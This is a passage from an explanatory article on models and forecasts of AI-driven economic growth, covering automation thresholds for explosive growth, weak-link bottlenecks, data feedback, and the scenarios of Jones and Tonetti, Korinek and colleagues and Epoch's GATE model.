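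Other models imply a weaker effect. If experiments have to be done in sequence, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and technology can improve no faster than a fixed rate. Competition could also slow research. Firms pay for innovation because they expect to profit from it before a rival produces something better. Faster progress gives them less time to do so, so they may not invest enough to keep growth accelerating, even when the technology would allow it.

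### Better chips and better software

Research on AI itself may have a stronger feedback loop than average research, because better chips and software directly enlarge the AI workforce. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this with separate research sectors that improve one another. The size of the AI workforce depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficiently software uses it. Growth becomes explosive, in their sense of accelerating without limit, if

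f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy, where Y is the production of goods and services, S is software research, H is hardware research and A is research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that kind of research, and 1 − α is the labour share, about 0.6. Davidson and colleagues put β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1, based on past research effort and the progress it produced.

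If the AI workforce grows by 1%, each term gives the percentage by which one kind of feedback eventually enlarges it further. The table's last column gives each term's size if AI does all of that work.

| Term | Feedback | Size with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | AI produces more goods and services, and the extra income buys chips | 1.00 |
| f_S/β_S | AI improves the software that AI runs on | 1.00 |
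| f_H/β_H | AI improves chips | 5.00 |
| f_A/((1 − α)β_A) | AI improves other technology, which raises income and buys chips | 0.54 |

The full-automation values add up to 7.54. If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the total reaches 1 when that share is about 13% (1/7.54). If AI works only on software and hardware research, the values add up to 6 and the threshold is about 17%. For hardware research alone, the threshold is 20%.

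If AI takes over only software research, the total reaches its maximum of 1 when AI does all of it. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but only by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Software then improves exponentially if the stock of chips is fixed, and faster than exponentially if the stock is growing. This result is sensitive to β_S. At 0.8, software research alone could produce a singularity, while at 1.2 a singularity would require a contribution from another sector. The last term is the loop gain from the simpler model. Full automation of production alone also gives exactly 1, which matches the steady exponential growth of an economy where Y = AK.

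The thresholds are low mostly because of hardware. A β_H of 0.2 means that 1% more research effort eventually gives 5% more computing per dollar. This estimate reflects decades of rapid progress in semiconductors, and some of that progress may have come from advances in other industries. If β_H were 1, like β_S, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%, and hardware research alone could no longer cross it.

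### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and the equations reach a singularity within six years. The four terms add up to about 1.33, of which software contributes 1.00. The simulation forecasts what would follow this degree of automation, but not when it will arrive.

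Such an early date is possible because AI has been improving much faster than the economy grows. With a feedback exponent of 0.25, a quantity that grows hyperbolically reaches its singularity in 200 years if it starts at 2% annual growth, but in less than six if it is already doubling every year. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

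GDP would respond much later. If AI does 5% of ordinary production, a thousandfold increase in the AI workforce raises output through those tasks by only about 41%. National accounts could look fairly normal for most of the six years, even if the model were correct. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that any explosion that starts in research would show little sign beforehand in conventional economic statistics.

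### What the threshold leaves out

The condition determines whether growth eventually accelerates without limit. When that happens also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start and how long each improvement takes to produce the next. Designing a chip and building a factory for it takes years, for example, while a software change can take effect much sooner. Ord argues that economic models of this kind make a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because reaching one would require the time between successive improvements to fall rapidly towards zero.

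The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means that enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises total research input about fourfold, a millionfold increase raises it about sixteenfold, and there is no upper limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises research input by at most 56%, including the gain from moving people to the tasks that AI cannot do. Automating a fixed 20% of tasks could then never sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, so the share of tasks that AI does would have to keep rising after it crossed a 13% or 20% threshold.

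These thresholds are low enough that AI may already be close to one or past it. An economy just above the threshold would look much like one just below it for a long time, especially if each round of improvement took several years. If the four terms add up to 0.95, each improvement produces another that is 95% as large, whereas if they add up to 1.05, each is 5% larger than the last. After five improvements, the combined effect is 4.5 times the first improvement in the former case and 5.5 times in the latter. After fifty, it is 18 times and 209 times.

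Ordinary growth today is thus compatible with automation being slightly above the threshold, but is not evidence that it is. The automated share is also easy to overestimate, because the model weights each task by its share of total costs and counts it as automated only if AI does it in place of people. An AI system that writes a fifth of a laboratory's code has automated less than a fifth of its research if most of the cost and effort goes into other work. If careful measurement put automation well above the threshold for many years, and neither AI progress nor growth accelerated, the most likely explanations would be that the elasticity is below 1 or that ideas get harder to find faster than estimated.

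### Data as a second source of feedback

Automated research may also need information that only the wider economy can supply. Trammell and Korinek point out that even many brilliant virtual researchers could run short of observations from factories, hospitals and offices. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model this constraint and find that it can produce its own feedback loop without a separate research sector.

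In one model, doing a task generates data that make machines better at it, though each additional piece of data helps less than the last. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation spreads slowly in the long run. The share of tasks that people do declines as a power of time, so each halving of that share takes longer than the one before. Early progress can also be uneven. If data from software work mostly help with other software work, machines there become so productive that firms keep adding capital to that sector, which can delay automation elsewhere.

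The result changes when people can invest in more machines. More machines produce more output and more data, the data make all the machines more productive, and the extra output pays for still more machines. Farboodi and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified economy in which Y = AK and A rises as a power of output. If people invest a share s of output and machines wear out at rate δ, output grows at least as fast as

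g = sA − δ, with A = Y^ω

When output is large enough that wear and tear matters little, this is the hyperbolic equation with ω as the feedback exponent. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output and consumption in their model can become unbounded by a finite date, at which point machines do every task. The proof holds even if machines wear out quickly, data bring steeply diminishing returns, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

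In the model, machines can eventually become good at every task, so poor substitution between tasks does not prevent the explosion. This assumes that enough data can make machines productive without limit and that data never lose their value. Both assumptions are debatable, since customers, laws and products change, and records of old work may be of little use for new work. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people would keep an advantage in newly invented tasks while data on them were scarce. The proof shows that bottlenecks need not be permanent, but not how quickly machines would overcome them.

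### A burst of growth that ends

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth. Two of them, increasing returns and a fast-growing machine workforce, could sustain rapid growth until land, energy or some other input ran short. The third, rapid automation of many existing tasks, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so the explosive growth it causes is temporary.

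The gain in output depends on how many tasks people still have to do and how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose AI provides practically unlimited labour for 90% of tasks, and people concentrate on the other 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If that rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. They note that all the world's computing hardware at the time could simulate perhaps 100 million workers at most, which is far from unlimited labour. If AI increased the input to each task only tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with complete automation. The share of tasks left to people is also uncertain. If it were 25% instead of 10%, unlimited AI labour would raise output 16-fold. Over 40 years, that would mean average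 growth of about 7% a year.

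## Why might AI's effect on output level off?

Machines could do most of an economy's work almost for free and still add only modestly to growth, because output also depends on the work that people still do. Economists call a task a weak link if production needs it, it improves slowly and other tasks cannot easily replace it. The idea comes from Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the theory to AI and concludes that growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on whatever else limits production.

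AI's effect on output eventually levels off if people permanently keep some essential tasks, because those tasks limit total output. If machines take over these tasks one by one, the remaining ones only delay the acceleration.

### The weak-link formula

The elasticity of substitution σ determines how much a weak link matters. With σ = 0.5, tasks combine into total output according to the equation

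1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

Y₁ is how much of the first task the economy does, and a₁ is that task's weight. Journey times add up in the same way. If a trip takes two hours on a plane and two hours getting to and from airports, an infinitely fast plane would only halve it.

In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of national income. Suppose AI makes a group of tasks with a combined income share s infinitely productive, while the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed. The group's terms fall to zero, 1/Y falls to 1 − s times its earlier value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below 1, the same steps work with the more general equation

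Y^(−ρ) = a₁Y₁^(−ρ) + a₂Y₂^(−ρ) + …, with ρ = (1 − σ)/σ

and output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this factor for several income shares and elasticities.

| Income share of the infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
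| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country just 2% richer, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the gain stays finite as long as the infinitely productive share is below 100%, and much of the gain comes as that share nears 100%. With σ = 0.5, output rises tenfold when the share goes from zero to 90%, and tenfold again when it goes from 90% to 99%. If σ is 1 or more, a single infinitely productive task is enough to make output infinite.

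The formula leaves out the extra labour that displaced workers could supply to the remaining tasks. Including it raises the gain from tenfold to 100-fold when 90% of tasks are automated and σ = 0.5, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about rapid automation. This extra gain is realistic only to the extent that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to all cognitive work, defined as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They assume that this work earns a third of GDP and set σ at 0.3, so infinite productivity in all of it would raise GDP by only 19%. If the displaced office workers took physical jobs and doubled the labour available there, with the stock of machines unchanged, the same equation would give a gain of 48%, which is large but still a level effect.

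The value of σ is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and those estimates partly reflect firms switching tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of income has fallen since 2000 even as computing power grew enormously, which is what a σ below 1 would produce. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), they now use 0.2. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's latest journal article in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%, which is the value the formula gives for σ = 0.2.

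### How much did past automation contribute?

The formula describes a single jump, whereas automation has continued for centuries. Jones and Tonetti measure how much it has contributed to US growth since 1950, using a model in which either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. Firms hand a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people barely do. In the model,

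TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is people's improvement at their tasks plus productivity growth from any other source. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do, in percentage points a year.

To estimate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how much work machines did in the past, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and then to judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for US private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so the share that people do shrank by about 1.7% a year.

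The other terms follow from official data. The effective productivity of US labour, which adjusts output per worker for labour's share of income, rose 2.3% a year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, each task gets more labour, and in the model this alone raises labour's productivity by 1.7%/(1 − σ), or about 2.4% a year. Subtracting this leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Since TFP grew 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the difference was 9.5 points. Both figures are lower bounds, and they assume that firms mainly automated tasks with high labour costs. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because work that is hard for people, such as arithmetic, tends to be easy for machines.

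If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines already in use had kept improving, the US would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to output, because the tasks that haven't been automated hold it back. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti still attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

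These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of how people worked decades ago. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and almost all TFP growth comes from the baseline. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error, but repetition would not reveal a bias common to every run.

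### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines better at every task. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set β, which governs how quickly ideas get harder to find, to 3, close to the usual estimate for the US economy. The simulations start in 2020 and differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

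In the slower simulation, machines keep the lead they have had in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. The gain by 2060 was 19% in an earlier version of the paper and 15% in Jones's slides from May 2026. The paper's title page carries the warning that "the numbers may change", but all three estimates imply that AI adds less than half a percentage point a year to growth over four decades.

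In the faster simulation, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In his May slides, growth starts at 4.7% a year and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040. The corresponding rates in the March version of the paper were 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6%, with income becoming infinite just before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Actual US growth in 2020 was far below 4.7%, so the dates are best read as the number of years after a jump to the simulation's starting rate.

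The slow simulation is not a forecast that AI's effect will level off. Its feedback loop has a strength of 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth explodes. Once people do only a tiny share of tasks, growth settles at

0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year

where 1% is population growth. The economy takes so long to approach this rate that growth barely changes within a lifetime. The long-run figure is also fragile, since a loop strength of 0.90 would give 9% and a strength of 1 would give an explosion. In this simulation the growth rate follows an S-curve, while output itself keeps accelerating for a very long time.

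If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows. It is then limited by how fast people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year, well below today's growth rate. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, these two outcomes and the middle case are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Weak links delay the explosion considerably, even in the fast simulation. The simulation's feedback loop has a strength of 2.06, which corresponds to a feedback exponent ε of about 1.06. With this exponent, a simple hyperbola that starts from 4.2% growth reaches its singularity after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 years because people still do some of the essential work for most of that time.

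Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in this model is specific to AI. For example, the model assumes that research improves machines by the same proportion at every task, although firms would gain most from improving the bottlenecks. Jones also points out that bottlenecks earn high returns. But firms had this incentive throughout the past 75 years, so the measured automation rate presumably already includes their response to it.

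The data are a more serious problem. Coey doubts that numbers fitted to past decades will still hold when AI can search the research literature, combine earlier ideas and choose better experiments. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. And it assigns each task to either a person or a machine, although many people now use AI to do their own work better. This last simplification matters a lot if some tasks stay with people for good, because the economy's final growth rate then equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% for that rate "via introspection". If AI tools helped people improve by 2% a year at the last human tasks, growth would settle near its present rate instead of collapsing. Coey concedes that such changes are much easier to propose than to build into a model.

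### One-off gains and the spread of AI

Other economists estimate only what AI will add over the next ten years. They use a simple rule that holds for small improvements whatever the value of σ: cutting the cost of a task by 10% raises TFP by 10% of that task's share of the economy. For AI, the calculation is

TFP gain = share of work that AI can do × part of it worth automating × cost saving

This gives a one-off gain because it covers a fixed group of tasks and a fixed saving on each. It leaves out new products and faster research.

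Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate uses roughly 20% for the share of work that AI can do, 23% for the part of that work worth automating within a decade, and 15% for the cost saving. Their product is about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to the empirical choices that go into the formula. Because the three inputs multiply, making each one a little more than twice as large raises the result tenfold. The inputs are also likely to change within the decade, as AI systems become capable of more kinds of work and cheaper to run.

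A one-off gain does not arrive all at once. At first few firms use a new technology, and others have few examples to copy. Adoption speeds up as more firms use it, then slows as fewer are left to adopt. If the yearly number of new adopters is proportional both to the firms that already use the technology and to those that don't, the share of firms using it follows the logistic curve,

share = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

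where t₀ is the year in which half of firms have adopted and k measures the speed of adoption. The technology adds most to growth in year t₀, when it adds the total gain multiplied by k/4.

Aghion and Bunel's rate amounts to a total gain of 7% over ten years. If AI adoption goes from 10% to 90% of firms in 11 years, k is 0.4 and a total gain of that size adds 0.7 percentage points to growth in the peak year. If the same spread takes 44 years, the peak is less than 0.2 points. Jones says that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

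Successive S-curves can also add up to steady growth. If each new generation of AI starts to spread before the gains from the last one run out, productivity can keep rising for as long as new generations arrive. Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have worked this way, each keeping growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed. In his most pessimistic scenario, AI is the next of these inventions. It would be very valuable, because growth would slow without it, but the growth rate would stay at 2%.

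### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with AI developers that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they accept that standard growth theory allows output to explode too. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% a year in rich countries extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require five things:

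1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI makes cheap.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The weak-link argument also applies to what people buy. If AI makes legal documents almost free, people will probably spend less on them in total and more on things that AI has not made cheap, such as houses in good locations or care from another person. Further progress in legal software then adds less and less to GDP.

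Weak links also make cyberattacks more dangerous. In his essay of the same title as his talk (2026), Jones points out that one broken link is enough to break a chain, so AI could do harm quickly while its benefits arrive slowly. For example, an attack on the payment system could stop much of the economy, even though payments account for a small part of GDP.

The five conditions are less demanding than they look if meeting one makes the others more likely. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17%. But an AI system general enough to automate most work would probably automate research as well, which would raise the joint probability. Explosive growth also doesn't strictly require explosive technological progress. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Moll and Imas show that a textbook model can produce explosive growth, at least for a while, simply by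 replacing labour with capital.

Moll and Imas offer annual growth of 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast. They recommend thinking first about the level of income. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and increasing it tenfold requires 16.6%. Growth of 4–5% would be a dramatic change from 2%, but a level effect could produce it. In the table of weak-link gains, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by half when σ is 0.5. If that gain arrived over 15 years on top of 2% growth, growth would average 4.8% a year over that period and then return to 2%.

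They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Losing the bet would be strong evidence that growth has become explosive. But even in Jones's fastest scenario, growth stays below 15% until 2040, so a win would provide little evidence about which curve the economy is on.

### Land, energy and other physical limits

Some weak links would remain even if machines could do everything that people do. AI cannot create more land, and it needs energy and minerals. The weak-link formula can be used to estimate roughly how far output could rise before these limits stopped it. Natural resources receive about 5% of income. If everything else became infinitely productive while the supply of resources stayed fixed, output would rise 20-fold with σ = 0.5 and 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3.

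An economy growing at 30% a year takes about 11 years to grow 20-fold, so a ceiling of 20 times today's output leaves room for a decade of explosive growth. But if growth slows smoothly on the way to that ceiling, it may never become explosive. With this ceiling, the damped hyperbola that starts at 2% growth with ε = 1 peaks at about 10% a year.

People can expand the supply of resources by building more solar panels and mining poorer ores, and they can use less material for each product. Even 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would support an economy more than 50 times the present size at today's energy use per unit of output. Physical limits could therefore constrain output at anywhere from a few times to thousands of times today's level, depending on how quickly industry can expand supply and find substitutes. It takes years to get permits and to build power lines and mines, and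 these delays are likely to slow growth long before the planet runs short of energy.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including physical limits, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They were less sure about regulation, bottlenecks in physical production and the speed of automation, so they did not think high confidence in explosive growth was warranted.

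### How fast would machines have to take over the remaining work?

Jones and Tonetti's model gives an idea of how fast AI would have to take over the remaining tasks to cause the explosion that Davidson and colleagues consider possible despite bottlenecks. As long as labour's share of income is stable,

growth in output per person ≈ automation rate/(1 − σ) + people's own improvement

where the automation rate is the percentage by which the share of tasks that people do shrinks each year. With σ at 0.3 and no improvement by people, growth of 30% a year requires that share to shrink by about 17% a year. It would fall from 19%, its level in 2023, to 1% in about 16 years. Since 1950 it has shrunk by about 1.7% a year, a tenth of the required rate, and even in the computer industry it has shrunk by only about 4%.

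The elasticity affects this requirement much less than it affects the gain from a single jump. People's share of tasks has to shrink by 12% a year if σ is 0.5, and by 19% a year if σ is 0.2. Either rate is many times the historical one. Someone who expects explosive growth can therefore accept the weak-link formula, even with a low σ, but has to believe that economy-wide automation will become roughly ten times faster than it has ever been.

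Bayesian Investor, an economics and investing blog, defends that belief. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will do general labour as well as a typical person. The blog's forecast is by about 2030, whereas Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. Past machines each did one job, so firms had to automate tasks separately. A system that can learn any job might take over hundreds of tasks at once, including some that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Energy and materials would then become the main weak links.

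The evidence for this is much stronger for office work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on tests by the organisation METR, which show that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, mostly in software. It infers that robots will follow the same pattern and that the main obstacles now are ordinary engineering problems. Recent demonstrations of dexterous robots partly support this, but they do not show that robots can do the work reliably or more cheaply than people.

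In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do many things besides reading scans, so a machine that does part of the job can make the rest more valuable. An AI system that could do all of a radiologist's tasks would instead make radiologists' work less valuable.

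The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will go from automating parts of jobs to automating whole jobs, and do so in most occupations at about the same time. We cannot settle this from the historical automation rate because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, before AI systems could do much of the work in question.

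## What growth do models, forecasters and investors expect?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to a singularity within a few years of automating software research. The table compares the main ones. It includes a low estimate that the Forecasting Research Institute cites from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. It also includes *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy built for the research organisation Epoch AI.

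| Source | Date | Horizon | Growth or output | Shape of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | TFP 0.7% higher in total | Levels off |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | 2035 and 2075 | GDP 1.5% and 3.7% higher | Levels off |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' main forecast | 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | 2.5% a year | Steady growth |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' forecast if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | 3.3% and 3.5% a year | Growth rate rises, then nearly levels off |
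| Moll and Imas, baseline | 2026 | 10–15 years | 4–5% a year | Not specified |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower simulation | 2026 | 2075 | 2.5% a year | Accelerates very slowly |
| Jones, faster simulation | 2026 | 2040 | 13.0% a year | Accelerates |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2026 | 2030 | GDP 1.6% higher, growing 2.4% a year | Stops before the shape shows |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 2026 | 2030 | GDP 8.3% higher, growing 5.4% a year | Stops before the shape shows |
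| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2026 | 2030 | GDP 32.4% higher, growing 15.4% a year | Stops before the shape shows |
| *GATE*, default settings | 2025 | 2027 | 23% a year | Accelerates, then settles at a high constant rate |
| Bayesian Investor | 2026 | 2040 | At least 30% a year | Accelerates |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | 2026 | Within 6 years of its start | Singularity | Accelerates without limit |
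| Roodman, median | 2020 | 2047 | Singularity | Hyperbolic |

These figures are forecasts in different senses. The economists reported what they expect, Korinek and colleagues worked out what would follow from assumptions they chose, and Roodman extended a historical curve. The same growth rate can also occur on very different growth paths. The economists' main forecast for 2050 and Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation for 2075 are both 2.5% a year, but only the simulated economy later grows much faster.

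### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Jones wrote their paper with three colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They say their scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities. Each scenario sets how much of the economy's work AI can do by 2030, how much of that work people use it for, and how much it raises productivity on each task. "Work" here means the tasks people were paid to do in 2024, weighted by their wages.

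All three scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could help with 14% of work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
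| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The TFP gains come from the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, labour earns 60% of income at the start, AI does 30% of the work, and productivity on that work rises 2.2-fold, which is 0.80 as a natural logarithm:

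TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144

The exact calculation gives 13.4%, a little less than this. The product is 20 times as large as in the modest scenario, mostly because AI does 7.5 times as much of the work. The extreme scenario therefore depends mainly on how fast AI spreads. AI's share of all work would have to double about every nine and a half months to go from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years.

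Higher TFP accounts for less than half of the extreme scenario's gain in GDP. Extra capital supplies the rest and also makes up for the output lost when unemployment rises to 11.9%. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so a 56% increase is worth about two years of output. Investors would have to build it in three and a half years, on top of ordinary investment. This would require extra investment of more than half of GDP every year, while Western countries have often invested about 20% of GDP in total.

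Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds strongly to higher returns because much of it would be computing equipment, which firms can finance from abroad and install within a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the gain in GDP shrinks from 32% to 21%. Even the smaller gain requires a 34% larger capital stock. A shortage of construction workers, power or chips could therefore keep growth well below 15% even if AI improved as fast as the scenario assumes.

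The acceleration to 15% growth is also the steep part of an S-curve. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's abilities and its use both follow logistic curves, and that AI can eventually do all cognitive work, which is 62% of all work, but no physical work. Their forecast stops in 2030, largely because robots might improve quickly after that. If the extreme scenario's curves continued and the gain per task kept rising at the same pace, AI would add about 7 percentage points to TFP growth in 2030 but only about 4 in 2033, because it would be running out of new cognitive work to take over. Even if AI did all cognitive work for free, TFP would end up about 2.6 times as high as without AI. So growth of 15% in 2030 could be part of a large one-time rise in the level of output rather than hyperbolic growth.

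Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, says that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues choose the path of AI's productivity gains directly, so the numbers they enter already include any effect of self-improvement.

Economic data cannot yet distinguish the scenarios because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

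### Epoch's GATE model

Korinek and colleagues assume a pace of AI progress, whereas in GATE the pace depends on how much the economy invests. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Using more effective compute to train AI systems lets them do a wider range of tasks, and using more to run them lets them do more work, as if the economy had hired extra workers. This raises output, part of which pays for further investment.

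*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do roughly 50–70% of tasks. Weak links slow growth less than Potlogea and Ho had expected, even though the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.6.

The weak-link formula may explain why growth could be so fast before full automation. With that elasticity, and with displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour for 30% of tasks would raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year if spread over five years. Growth of 20% at this stage could therefore also be a level effect.

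The default settings also give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch's researchers therefore added three optional obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors do not know how much work AI will eventually be able to do.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI do not move to other tasks.

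With all three included, the model has the world economy growing 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE cannot show whether growth would then be hyperbolic, because AI does not affect total factor productivity in the model's wider economy, although AI hardware and software do improve through research. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues explain that letting research raise productivity everywhere would often produce hyperbolic growth. Consumption would then have no upper bound, and their method of choosing the best investment path would be hard to apply. They say that models without this feedback often predict a growth plateau after full automation. The plateau in GATE is therefore not evidence against a singularity, and neither is the absence of a singularity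 in Korinek and colleagues' model.

Potlogea and Ho are only moderately confident in explosive growth because they expect every existing model, including their own, GATE, to be wrong in important ways. GATE leaves out slow adoption, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of AI firms, all of which could reduce growth. It also leaves out faster research in other fields and the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software, either of which could raise growth. Potlogea and Ho think it is a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

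They find the confident sceptics harder to understand, because growth accelerates in most of their simulations even after they add the obstacles that sceptics mention. This is a fair challenge to the view that weak links alone make rapid growth impossible. But the simulations share the same basic structure, so they are not independent evidence. If that structure makes growth implausibly fast in 2027, it may also make growth too fast later. The three obstacles also may not be the ones that matter most.

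### What economists and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela led the study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do in 2030:

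- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
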